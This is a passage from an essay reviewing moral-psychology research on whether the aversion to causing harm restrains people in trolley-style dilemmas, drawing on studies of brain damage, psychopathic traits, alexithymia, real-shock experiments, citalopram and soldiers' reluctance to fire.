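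Van den Stock and colleagues suggest that the disease dulls mild emotions first, so the high-conflict scenarios still upset the patients enough to make them refuse, while the low-conflict ones no longer did. But healthy people had rated both kinds of scenario as about equally emotional. A better explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that this dementia often damages people's knowledge of social rules. Patients who have lost both that knowledge and the aversion to causing harm have little left to stop them from accepting a selfish harm.

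The difference may not be real, though. Its p-value was 0.021 in a one-tailed test, or about 0.04 in an ordinary two-tailed test, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several kinds of scenario. The patients' damage also differed from that of the vmPFC patients, as seven of the 13 had lost tissue mainly in the temporal lobes.

The evidence that the patients' answers were related to emotion is stronger. Patients who were worse at recognizing emotions in faces accepted more of the low-conflict harms, with a correlation of −0.59 after controlling for general mental decline. Patients who accepted more of these harms also had less gray matter in the vmPFC. With only 13 patients, both results need replication.

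"Utilitarian" is an odd name for these answers. One low-conflict scenario asks whether to leave a bleeding hiker by the road, where he will probably lose his leg, because his blood would ruin a car's leather seats. Van den Stock and colleagues counted agreeing to leave him as utilitarian, although a utilitarian would put the leg before the seats. *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* raises a broader version of this problem. Utilitarianism is supposed to express concern for everyone, so it is puzzling that people who are losing their concern for others should seem more utilitarian. Agreeing to leave the hiker suggests that the disease has weakened a restraint on harm, but it is not evidence of a wish to do the most good.

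### Hippocampal damage and the opposite pattern

If losing the aversion makes people accept more sacrifices, people with stronger emotional reactions might accept fewer. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, reported this pattern in five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after an inflammation of the brain. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, helps people remember events and picture scenes. The researchers gave the patients and 11 healthy men of similar age and intelligence a British version of the same 50 scenarios.

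The patients accepted 33.8% of the high-conflict sacrifices, while the healthy men accepted 65.0%. The two groups gave similar answers to every other kind of scenario, and nobody reported trouble keeping track of the stories, so memory problems probably don't explain the difference.

When McCormick and colleagues asked the participants how they had decided, most of the patients described a gut feeling against harming even one person. The healthy men described a similar feeling, but said they had then thought about the lives they could save. They also pictured the high-conflict scenes in vivid detail, which the patients tended not to do. The researchers concluded that the patients couldn't imagine the rescue well enough to overcome their first reaction, and compared this to relying on stored, model-free values.

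Judging by their skin conductance, the patients seem to have been more aroused in general, rather than more averse to harming people in particular. In the high-conflict scenarios their readings averaged 0.68 in standardized units, compared with −0.01 for the healthy men, but they were also higher in every other kind of scenario, including one about choosing a route for a turnip harvester. From the non-moral scenarios to the high-conflict ones, the patients' average rose by 0.40 and the healthy men's by 0.25, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in how their readings varied across scenarios.

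Their answers may therefore reflect a weaker pull toward saving the larger group rather than a stronger aversion to causing harm. Process dissociation could help separate the two, because a weaker pull would lower U while a stronger aversion would raise D. As it stands, the study is better evidence that picturing the benefits helps people accept a sacrifice than that brain damage can strengthen the aversion.

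McCormick and colleagues report that the six vmPFC patients in the 2007 study accepted an average of 70.5% of the high-conflict sacrifices (standard deviation 29 points), only slightly more than the 65.0% that the healthy British men accepted. Comparing people across countries and years is risky, and the patients did differ from the comparison groups in their own study. But a group this small can look unusual partly because of who happens to be in the comparison group, so the independent Italian result is especially valuable.

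The hippocampal result has less support. Craver and colleagues, also in 2016, found no unusual preference for deontological responses among patients whose damage included the hippocampus but extended beyond it. They asked participants what was morally acceptable, whereas McCormick and colleagues asked what participants would do. McCormick and colleagues suggest that asking about acceptability is less emotional and encourages more abstract thinking. If so, McCormick's patients may have differed from other people more in what they felt able to do than in what they thought was right.

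## Psychopathic traits, reduced aversion and concern for the greater good

Brain damage that blunts the aversion is rare, so studies of it are small. Psychopathic traits are easier to study because ordinary people have them to different degrees. Researchers can give hundreds of students a questionnaire and see whether the more callous ones accept more sacrifices. But these traits also make the brake claim harder to test, because we can't assume that a callous person wanted to save the five.

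Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, gave 208 undergraduates 14 sacrificial dilemmas and three personality questionnaires. One measured psychopathic traits, with statements such as "I like to see fist-fights". Another measured Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people), and the third measured the feeling that life has no meaning. Students who scored higher on any of the three tended to favor the sacrifices more, with correlations of 0.38 for psychopathic traits, 0.35 for Machiavellianism and 0.21 for meaninglessness. Controlling for gender and for a wish to look good changed these figures only slightly.

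In nine of the dilemmas, the participant would be among the people saved, as when a submarine captain shoots an injured sailor so that the air will last for everyone else. The correlation with psychopathic traits averaged 0.27 in those nine and 0.15 in the other five, which include the footbridge case. Callous students may therefore have been thinking partly of themselves. But three of the five involve flipping a switch rather than attacking someone, which could also explain the difference.

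Bartels and Pizarro imagine a man who likes the thought of pushing someone off a bridge, whether or not it would save anybody. He would give the utilitarian response in the footbridge case, but it would be silly to infer that utilitarianism had persuaded him. They do not conclude that utilitarians are psychopaths, or that callous students believe in utilitarianism.

### Offenders and the average result

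If callous students accept more sacrifices, offenders with psychopathy should accept even more. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, describe two studies of offenders that seem to disagree. Cima and colleagues (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged the dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners accepted more of the harms in impersonal dilemmas. In personal dilemmas, psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety accepted more harm than anxious ones.

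The result for anxiety is what we would expect if aversion acts as a brake. Fagan, Kofler and colleagues (2020), in *Somatic Marker Production Deficits Do Not Explain the Relationship between Psychopathic Traits*, write that researchers use anxiety to distinguish two kinds of psychopathy. People with primary psychopathy have little anxiety and weak emotional reactions, while people with secondary psychopathy have strong emotions that they control badly. So an anxious prisoner may be callous in many ways and still feel sick at the thought of pushing someone.

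The two studies may not conflict. Marshall and colleagues list a correlation between psychopathy and utilitarian responses of 0.02 for Cima's study, based on 32 men, and 0.33 for Koenigs's, based on 48. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.37 in the first case and from 0.05 to 0.56 in the second, so a correlation of 0.2 would fit both.

Bartels and Pizarro suggest another reason why studies of offenders often find nothing. Prisoners, unlike students, may worry that their answers will affect their treatment or release, and so say what they think a normal person would say. This is plausible, but Marshall and colleagues pooled the research and found no reliable difference between offenders and other groups. They had few studies of offenders, so they could easily have missed a difference.

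Across 17 samples, psychopathic traits and utilitarian responses had a small average correlation of 0.16. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 55% of people with above-average psychopathic traits would also give more utilitarian responses than average, compared with 45% of everyone else. Guessing who is callous from their answers to trolley problems would therefore be only slightly more accurate than chance.

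The results also varied far more than chance would explain. The average was 0.30 in four samples that used one common questionnaire and 0.06 in eight that used another, perhaps partly because the questionnaires define psychopathic traits differently. Publication bias may also have inflated the average. Across all the moral tests that Marshall and colleagues pooled, including some that don't use sacrifices, published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, although this difference wasn't quite significant.

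One apparent mistake, by contrast, lowers the average. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of 232 people in which participants with more psychopathic traits thought the sacrifices less wrong. Marshall and colleagues list the result as −0.33, as if those participants had been less willing to accept the sacrifices. Reversing the sign would raise the average to roughly 0.2, which is still small.

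The same sign error makes it hard to interpret a result that would otherwise count against the brake claim. If callous people accept sacrifices because violence doesn't upset them, their traits should predict their choices best in personal dilemmas. Marshall and colleagues instead found correlations of 0.06 for personal dilemmas and 0.09 for impersonal ones. But Kahane's participants judged only personal dilemmas, so correcting the error would presumably make the personal correlation the larger of the two.

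### Does weaker aversion explain the link?

A callous person might accept a sacrifice because violence doesn't upset him, because he doesn't care about the victim, or because he likes breaking rules. Indrajeet Patil proposed in 2015 that people with more psychopathic traits are more willing to approve of the push because they have less action aversion, meaning they find it less unpleasant to perform a violent act.

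Marshall and colleagues list the overall correlation between callousness and approving of the push in Patil's study of 404 people as only 0.03, but two opposing influences may be cancelling out. If weaker aversion to violence added 0.12 to the correlation and weaker concern for the five on the track subtracted 0.09, the total would be 0.03. Callous people would then be less reluctant to push and also less interested in the rescue. The 0.12 and 0.09 are made up, but they show why an overall correlation close to zero doesn't rule out Patil's explanation.

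Fagan and colleagues tested a related explanation by measuring the body's reaction to each dilemma. They recorded skin conductance in 100 Brooklyn College students during the 45 seconds they spent reading each dilemma, and compared it with skin conductance in the 15 seconds before. The students also filled in a questionnaire on primary and secondary psychopathic traits.

Students with more primary psychopathic traits accepted more harms in personal dilemmas (a correlation of 0.31) and somewhat more in impersonal ones (0.22). Secondary traits were not related to acceptance of either. Students whose skin conductance rose less while they read personal dilemmas also accepted more of those harms (−0.27). But students with more psychopathic traits did not react less, so weak reactions couldn't explain why they accepted more harm.

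The link between arousal and refusal supports the brake claim, but the other result makes psychopathic traits weaker evidence for it. If callous students sweat as much as others while contemplating a killing and still say yes more often, something besides a missing bodily reaction is affecting their answers. They may feel the aversion but give it little weight, or they may sweat from excitement, which skin conductance can't distinguish from distress.

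This study also has limitations. It had enough participants to detect only medium or large effects, and students with high scores may have milder problems than prisoners. Fagan and colleagues counted every yes to a moral dilemma as utilitarian, even when the question was whether to put false information on a résumé. Their students also accepted more personal harms (51%) than impersonal ones (39%), the reverse of the usual pattern, which suggests that the choice of dilemmas was unusual.

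People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions. A man may know that he is upset but not whether he is sad, frightened or angry. The condition is a useful comparison because it involves a problem with feeling but not a taste for manipulating people. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (Patil and Silani) studied it in 331 Italian speakers. Participants rated how appropriate it would be to push the man off the footbridge, and to flip a switch that sends toxic fumes away from five hospital patients and toward one.

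People with more alexithymia found the push more appropriate. Each point on a scale from 20 to 100 raised the odds of a higher rating by 2.5%, so ten points would raise them by about 28%. The increase for the fumes was 1.7% per point and fell just short of significance. Patil and Silani treat this as evidence that alexithymia matters only when the harm is personal, but 1.7% and 2.5% are too close to show that.

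They also found that people with more alexithymia reported less empathic concern, and that people with less empathic concern found the push more appropriate. From this they concluded that alexithymia makes people accept the sacrifice by weakening their concern for the victim. The evidence for this is thin, because their standardized estimate of the effect through empathic concern was only 0.015 and the confidence interval barely excluded zero. The survey also didn't measure action aversion, which may explain more of the link than empathic concern does.

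More surprisingly, people with more alexithymia reported more personal distress, such as going to pieces when someone needs help in an emergency. They seem to feel less warmth toward other people but to be more easily overwhelmed by other people's emotions. Personal distress was unrelated to how people judged the push, so a general tendency to get upset isn't what restrains people on the footbridge.

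### Less regard for rules, and no more for consequences

Researchers have found the same preference for sacrifice in people with autism, alexithymia and psychopathic traits, and they often attribute it to a lack of empathy in all three groups. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on the CNI model, points out that the groups are otherwise quite different. They might give the same answers for different reasons, which counting how often people endorse sacrifice would not reveal.

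*New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions* (Dolan, 2023) describes a study in which Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and Zuzanna Farny used the CNI model to examine why people with psychopathic traits answer moral dilemmas as they do. They gave 702 Polish adults three psychopathy questionnaires and 48 dilemmas. As in earlier research, people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to push the man off the footbridge. This held for every psychopathic trait that Dolan lists for that case.

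In the model, people who scored higher on any of the psychopathic traits studied were less sensitive to moral norms. On most traits, they were also more willing to act when others would rather stay out of it. But they were generally no more sensitive to consequences. The exception was fearless dominance, a mixture of boldness and social confidence, which was associated with slightly more attention to consequences. Paruzel-Czachura and Farny suggest that considering what an action will lead to may take some courage.

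In an invented example, Dora and Eric are equally sensitive to consequences (C = 0.40), but Dora cares more about norms (N = 0.60 versus 0.20) and is more inclined to avoid getting involved (I = 0.60 versus 0.40).

| Action | Dora's chance of acting | Eric's chance of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Harming someone to save several people | 50% | 69% |
| Harming someone for no greater good | 10% | 29% |

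In a study that used only ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, Eric would score as the more utilitarian of the two. But he is also more willing, by the same margin, to harm someone when doing so would make things worse. A real utilitarian would accept more harm that improves the overall outcome and less harm that worsens it.

Baron and Goodwin's objections to the CNI model apply here too. If callous people imagine benefits that the researchers didn't intend, the model will count some of their attention to consequences as indifference to norms. But this could explain a difference between callous people and others only if callous people imagined such benefits more often, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

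### Sacrifice without generosity

Another way to find out whether people who accept sacrifices care about the greater good is to ask them about situations in which they could do good without hurting anyone. Kahane and colleagues did this in four online studies of Americans, where they compared answers to personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, with other signs of concern, or lack of concern, for people in general.

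| Study by Kahane and colleagues | Participants | What they compared with utilitarian responses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | Leniency about cheating at work | 0.25 |
| 2 | 283 | Belief that only self-interested action is rational | 0.16 |
| 2 | 283 | Identification with all of humanity | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 2 | 283 | Share of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | −0.12 |
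| 3 | 190 | Belief in duties to poor foreigners and future generations | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4 | 232 | Judgments in seven dilemmas about giving up money, comfort or family ties for the greater good | 0.04 (not significant) |

The first study is the hardest to reconcile with the view that people who endorse these sacrifices are simply less squeamish about violence. One of its six workplace cases was about an underpaid executive who pads his expenses by about $3,000 a year. This involves no physical violence, so action aversion shouldn't affect how people judge it. But people who were readier to endorse pushing the man off the footbridge were also more lenient about the expenses. Psychopathic traits explained much of this, but people who thought the sacrifices less wrong were still slightly more lenient when Kahane and colleagues controlled for those traits.

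This study also casts doubt on Patil and Silani's explanation for alexithymia. When Kahane and colleagues considered psychopathic traits and empathic concern together, only the psychopathic traits predicted how wrong people thought the sacrifices were. Low empathic concern may therefore be linked to accepting a sacrifice partly because callous people have less empathic concern.

In the second study, people who gave more utilitarian responses said they would donate slightly less of the imaginary bonus. This result came from four dilemmas Kahane and colleagues had included in which the sacrifice would also save the participant. Endorsing those sacrifices was weakly associated with a smaller donation (r = −0.18), while endorsing sacrifices that would save only other people was almost unrelated to the donation (r = −0.04).

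The third and fourth studies are the best evidence that accepting sacrifices doesn't reflect a general concern for others. In the third, people who believed in duties to distant strangers also said they would give more of an imaginary bonus (a correlation of 0.49), so these attitudes go together, but approving of the push didn't go with them. In the fourth, the researchers told participants that the impartial choice would do more good, in case some people reject foreign aid because they think it doesn't work. They still found no relationship, although with this many participants they could have missed a weak one of up to about 0.17.

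Kahane and colleagues also let participants in the fourth study give away part of a real bonus of up to a dollar. Donations were not reliably related to responses to the sacrificial dilemmas, responses to the greater-good dilemmas or psychopathic traits. This is weak evidence about any of these measures, because 41% of people gave nothing and the sums were tiny.

A good reply to these findings is that someone who cares a lot about other people may want to save the five and also hate the thought of killing the one. Reynolds and Conway showed that simply counting answers can hide such opposing inclinations, and Kahane and colleagues used this sort of count. They controlled for psychopathic traits, but that doesn't separate the two inclinations in a kind person. We would therefore see no correlation if concern for the greater good pushed people toward the sacrifice while an equally strong aversion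 held them back.

Given this reply, it can still be true that some people accept sacrifices out of concern for others, but these answers can't be used to identify them. The researchers accept that some participants may reach the utilitarian response through careful thought rather than indifference to harm.

### The two parts of utilitarianism

Kahane and colleagues explain their results by separating the two demands of utilitarianism. They call impartial concern for everyone's welfare its positive part, and the rejection of any other moral rule that conflicts with this concern its negative part. An egoist rejects the positive part completely but agrees with much of the negative part, since he doesn't want to be constrained by rules against lying or hurting people either. They compare approving of the push to rejecting a religious rule against eating pork, which doesn't show that someone is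 an atheist, since many Christians reject the rule too.

Several of the same researchers later introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which follows this division. Its instrumental harm score corresponds to the negative part and its impartial beneficence score to the positive part.

The separate scores matter because a total could be misleading. A callous man who scores high on instrumental harm and low on impartial beneficence could have the same total as a gentle woman who gives half her income to charity and whose scores are the reverse. Paruzel-Czachura and Farny included the scale in their study and found that people with more psychopathic traits were more accepting of both instrumental harm and the sacrifices in trolley dilemmas. People who donate a kidney to a stranger have a different profile, distinguished by impartial beneficence.

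The scale measures what people believe, so it can't show whether someone accepts instrumental harm because they feel no aversion to it or because they have studied moral philosophy. It does at least help researchers distinguish tolerance for harm from concern for everyone's welfare.

In one respect, callousness did bring people closer to utilitarianism. In the fourth study by Kahane and colleagues, participants with more psychopathic traits were more willing to put the greater good before family and country, for example by saving an important peace negotiator instead of their own mother. The researchers suspect that this is because such people have weaker attachments. If so, they may choose the negotiator because they care less about their mother, and not, as a utilitarian would, because his work will save many lives.

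### What people do when little holds them back

People with more psychopathic traits are more willing to accept a killing that saves lives, but they are also more lenient about fraud at work and less sensitive to norms generally, and their answers depend more on what they would gain. If weak aversion made them utilitarians, they should be stricter than other people about harm that does no good.

This is strong evidence against treating a callous person as a utilitarian who simply lacks the aversion to causing harm. It is weaker evidence about what happens when someone loses only that aversion, because psychopathic traits involve much else. The vmPFC patients are a better guide here, since they had grown up with ordinary feelings and rules. They were more willing to sacrifice one person to save others, but showed no clear increase in selfish harm.

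The two groups suggest that the aversion restrains harm of any kind, and that what people do without it depends on what they wanted to begin with. Someone who cares about everyone's welfare and knows the likely consequences might do more good if violence upset her less. Bartels and Pizarro similarly say that emotionally detached people may be better able to act for the greater good in rare emergencies. But someone who cares mainly about himself would be freer to hurt people for his own benefit, and would have many more opportunities to do that than to save five strangers from a trolley.

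In the second study by Kahane and colleagues, participants judged each sacrifice and rated how likely they were to be able to go through with it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more confident that they could (a correlation of 0.37), even when they judged the act no more favorably than other people did (0.21). They were also more confident when they would be among those saved, whereas people with fewer of these traits gave similar ratings in either case. We would expect these results if aversion held back conduct as well as judgment, although callous people may also just like to think they could do it.

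## Whether the aversion stops people when the harm is real

Someone's confidence that he could push a man off a bridge is only an answer on a questionnaire. Facing a real victim could make people less willing to sacrifice someone, or more willing if they had refused on paper partly to look kind. The claim that aversion acts as a brake fits the first possibility better.

People probably can't predict which of these they would do. As Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) point out, hardly anyone has had to decide whom to kill or save, so people guess from intuition rather than experience. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* also raises the possibility that strange scenarios make people think in ways they normally wouldn't.

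### Five mice or one

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) built a real version of the switch case using mice, because they couldn't ethically use unwilling people. They brought 192 students to the laboratory one at a time. Each saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The experimenter then started the timer and stayed in the background. No mouse got a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

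Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button. Both groups had judged ten ordinary sacrificial dilemmas beforehand.

| Version | Students | Redirected the shock | Odds ratio for approval of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 83 | 66% | 2.14 |
| Real | 192 | 84% | 1.35 (not significant) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that students who had approved more of sacrifices were more likely to press the button.

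People were therefore more willing to hurt a mouse in front of them than an imaginary one. Bostyn and colleagues note that dual-process theory seems to predict the opposite, since a real dilemma should be more upsetting and so lead to more refusals. The students did find it upsetting, rating their discomfort at 5.34 out of 7 on average, with 59 giving the maximum rating. Those with more empathy for animals felt worse (a correlation of 0.28), but they were no less likely to press the button.

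This result fits poorly with the claim that aversion acts as a brake, but pressing a button doesn't resemble violence, so it shouldn't provoke much action aversion. The students may have been upset mainly by the prospect of mice in pain, and that distress gives them a reason to spare the five as well as the one. The experiment shows that people will redirect a real harm, which most of them also approve of in hypothetical cases, but it doesn't show that they would attack anyone.

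It is also unclear how real the harm seemed to the students. Asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shocks would come, they answered 55% on average. Only 12 had been completely certain, and leaving out the most skeptical students didn't change the results, but many of the others were probably unsure when they chose whether any shocks would come.

Psychopathic traits had a correlation of 0.24 with approval of sacrifices in the written dilemmas but didn't predict who pressed the button. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that the students who pressed it really were concerned about the greater good. This is plausible, since 84% of the students pressed it and that many can't all be unusually callous, although pressing it requires only a mild preference for fewer mice to suffer.

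The most criticized claim was that written dilemmas don't predict real behavior. Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that Bostyn and colleagues had found one significant result and one nonsignificant one without testing the difference between them. Their own test found no significant difference. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the real version of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 from the imagined version. Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that their study was much too small for this comparison, but still thought it more likely than not that written dilemmas predict imagined choices better than real ones.

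Plunkett and Greene (2019) made a different objection in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, arguing that researchers mainly use the dilemmas to study why the same person reacts differently to the switch and the footbridge, and only sometimes to sort people into types. If so, the dilemmas could predict individual conduct badly and still show that shoving someone feels worse than flipping a switch.

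### Shocks for people and pushes in virtual reality

Bostyn later ran a version with human victims and real shocks. *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* describes the setup. Participants entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to shock the third person instead. To do so, the participant had to go over to that person, make eye contact and push a button attached to their shoulder.

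*Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an early report on 438 participants, compared this with a version in which people could act from a distance. The version didn't affect their choices. The fuller report, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers 794 people in two studies and also found no effect of physical closeness. This time, answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted what people did.

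If people hate harming others up close, more of them should have refused when they had to look the victim in the eyes. But the button on the shoulder delivers the shock, so the participant doesn't hurt anyone with her own muscles, and personal force is the factor that matters most in the written dilemmas. The victims were also working with the researchers and had agreed to take part. Bostyn and colleagues argued in their paper on mice that willing victims distort the dilemma, and the same criticism applies here. A participant might feel much worse about shocking someone who had begged her not to.

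After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third changed their decision, mostly to share the pain fairly. One said he had deliberately done the opposite of what he did before. Anyone who spared the third person the first time but chose to have that person shocked the second time can't have had an overwhelming aversion to doing so.

Researchers can stage the footbridge case in virtual reality. According to Bostyn and colleagues, earlier studies found that people sacrificed someone more often in virtual reality than in written versions of the same dilemmas. *Simulating Moral Actions* made the push more physical, using a robotic device in one experiment and a lifelike human figure in another. People still acted more often than they did on a questionnaire. In McDonald and colleagues' virtual footbridge scene, about half of the students pushed the man.

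Participants in these studies know that the victim is a computer image, so they should have no concern about his suffering. They should still feel an aversion to pushing him, because people's bodies react even to pretend violence that they know is harmless. The high rates of pushing therefore suggest that many people can overcome this aversion when nothing else holds them back, although participants may just be treating the scene as a game.

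Real stakes don't always make people more willing to act. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, by Colman, Gold and Pulford, discusses a dilemma about taking donated meals away from some children so that others wouldn't lose theirs. People acted less often than they had predicted. Bostyn and Roets reply that the children were on another continent, wouldn't be affected for weeks, and would end up with more food than if the experiment had never happened. These differences would seem to make the choice easier, so they don't explain why people held back.

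Real stakes can make people more willing to cause harm even when it doesn't serve the greater good. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found that people were more willing to hurt someone for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical version. Questionnaires may therefore exaggerate people's restraint about causing harm in general, including selfish harm.

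Answers to written dilemmas still predict real choices somewhat. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. His 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. Those who had always chosen to lose the fewest lives were about 13 percentage points more likely to always destroy the fewest bonuses. But destroying a dollar isn't violent, so the link probably reflects how people weigh outcomes more than their aversion to causing harm.

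### The price of a stranger's pain

Experiments that let people earn money by giving shocks measure restraint more precisely. The Psychologist describes two by Molly Crockett and her colleagues, in which 80 people chose between options with different amounts of money and different numbers of painful shocks. The person choosing always got the money, but either that person or a stranger got the shocks. People needed about twice as much money to increase the stranger's shocks as to increase their own.

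Yu and colleagues express this with a number κ (kappa), which measures how much a person minds a shock compared with how much she wants the money:

V = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

She accepts the extra shocks more often than not when V is above zero, meaning the money per shock exceeds κ / (1 − κ). For example, someone with a κ of 0.20 for her own shocks needs more than 0.25 units of money for each one. If her κ for the stranger's shocks is 0.33, she needs more than about 0.50 for each of those.

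Crockett's group has found the same pattern in several studies, and an independent group replicated it using a different task, so it has much better support than most findings in this field.

This restraint applies to selfish harm, but it can also conflict with utilitarianism in a small way. Suppose a man would take a shock himself for 25 pence but won't give one to a stranger for 40 pence. If she minds shocks as much as he does, giving her the shock would increase their total well-being, because he would gain more from the money than she would lose from the pain. But he may have good reasons to refuse. He can't know how much the shock will hurt her, and he may think it unfair for her to get the pain while he gets the money.

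A brain-imaging study that Yu and colleagues describe suggests that distress at the stranger's pain doesn't explain the difference. People who favored the stranger more didn't respond more strongly to her pain, relative to their own, in any brain area. But their dorsal striatum, a region that helps people value rewards, responded less to the money they made by hurting her. They seem to have wanted the money less because of how they would get it. Yu and colleagues suggest that guilt or the expectation of blame may be the reason.

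### Strengthening the aversion with a drug

None of these experiments changed how much aversion people felt, but a drug could in principle do so. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reviews a 2010 experiment by Crockett and colleagues with citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain. Each participant judged sacrificial dilemmas after taking citalopram, after atomoxetine (which acts on a different brain chemical) and after a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken which.

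People were less willing to endorse harming one person to save many when they were on citalopram than when they were on either of the other two treatments. The drug affected only their answers to personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case. It strongly affected the group that scored higher on an empathy questionnaire and had almost no effect on the group that scored lower.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because people's prior beliefs about killing can't explain why their answers changed with the pill. But the drug may not have increased their aversion to harm specifically. Serotonin seems to make people hold back whenever they expect something unpleasant, even if holding back doesn't prevent it. Siegel and Crockett also describe a study by Pastötter and colleagues in which negative emotions made people more likely to answer "no" to whatever the researchers asked. When the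 question was whether it was permissible *not* to harm the one person, people in a bad mood said "no" more often, which meant endorsing the harm.

In the Ultimatum Game, played for real money, people taking citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers, while people with depleted serotonin rejected more. Rejecting an offer hurts the person who made it, so this fits the idea that citalopram makes people less willing to do harm. The vmPFC patients differed from other people in the opposite direction to those taking citalopram, giving more utilitarian responses in the dilemmas and rejecting more unfair offers. But accepting an unfair offer leaves the two players with more money in total, so citalopram moved people toward the better total outcome in the game even though it made them less utilitarian in the dilemmas.

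An experiment that Crockett and other colleagues published in 2015 is the closest anyone has come to testing the drug's effect on real harm. They gave citalopram to people who were choosing between money and real shocks. The drug made people give up more money to avoid shocks to a stranger, so it changed their conduct as well as their opinions. But it also made them give up more money to avoid shocks to themselves, which suggests that it made them dislike pain in general. The shocks also didn't save anyone, so the experiment doesn't show that a stronger aversion would stop people from harming one person to help several.

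### Soldiers who don't fire

War is the main setting in which ordinary people have to kill at close range, so writers on this subject often cite the claim that most soldiers can't bring themselves to do it. The claim comes from S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian who interviewed infantrymen during the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that no more than about a quarter of the riflemen in a typical battle fired their weapons at all, and he thought one reason was that they had grown up learning that killing is wrong. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, relied heavily on this figure in *On Killing* (1995), which argues that people have a powerful resistance to killing other people and that the resistance weakens with distance.

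Marshall's figure is very doubtful. The historian Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had probably never collected the data. Marshall's surviving notes contained no such statistics, and an officer who had accompanied him to interviews didn't remember him asking who had fired. Any calculation based on the figure is therefore unreliable too, including comparisons meant to show that modern training has overcome the resistance.

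Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret. A rifleman who doesn't fire may have no visible target, or may be afraid of giving away his position. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell didn't shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he held back partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow human being. But he also admitted that he was a poor shot and was mostly thinking about getting back to his own trench.

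We can reasonably conclude from accounts like this that soldiers sometimes hold their fire because they don't want to kill the man in front of them. Nobody knows how common this is. Such restraint is also poor evidence about utilitarian action specifically, since a soldier may doubt that killing the man will save anyone.

Grossman's claim about distance is somewhat plausible, since bomber crews killed enormous numbers of civilians without having to see them. But a man in a bomber differs from a man with a bayonet in many ways besides distance. He can't see whom he hits, he acts as part of a crew, and he may think of the target as a factory. The case of drone operators helps separate some of these factors, because they are thousands of miles away but can watch their victims on a screen, sometimes for days. Surveys have found symptoms of post-traumatic stress in some operators, so distance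 alone doesn't prevent distress. However, distress after a killing doesn't show that anything restrained the operator beforehand.

### Fear of blame and other reasons to hold back

People who hold back from a real harm may be avoiding blame rather than an unpleasant act. One participant in the human shock experiment said fate had decided who sat where and he didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim. He could have meant that he would feel terrible, that the victim would resent him, or that he had no right to decide. Any of these reasons would stop him from pressing the button, but only the first is clearly an aversion.

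Experiments could separate these motives by varying who finds out. Fear of blame should fade if nobody will know who pressed the button, whereas an aversion to the act should remain. In the mouse experiment the experimenter was in the room, and in the human one the victims could see who had approached them. Being watched could also make people more willing to act, if they expect others to blame them for letting five mice suffer. Guilt is harder to separate from aversion, because people can dread feeling guilty about something nobody else will discover.

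Experiments with real harm therefore suggest that aversion stops people mainly when they would gain from the harm themselves. People give up real money to avoid hurting strangers, and in one experiment citalopram made them give up more. There is much less evidence that aversion stops people from harming one person to save several. Most students redirected the shock to the single mouse, and having to approach a human victim didn't reduce people's willingness to act. But these studies used buttons and mild or fake shocks, and the human victims had volunteered. Shoving an unwilling man to his death should provoke far more aversion, and researchers can't ethically test whether that aversion would stop someone who believed he ought to push.

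## Whether the aversion makes decisions better or worse

A man who believes he ought to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five people from a trolley may feel an aversion that stops him. The aversion leads to four more deaths on balance if the push would have worked, but it saves the stranger's life if the trolley was going to stop anyway. Philosophers who argue about whether to trust the feeling therefore need to know whether it responds to anything that matters morally, and whether people who give in to it make better decisions on the whole than people who override it.

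### Killing by hand and killing by switch

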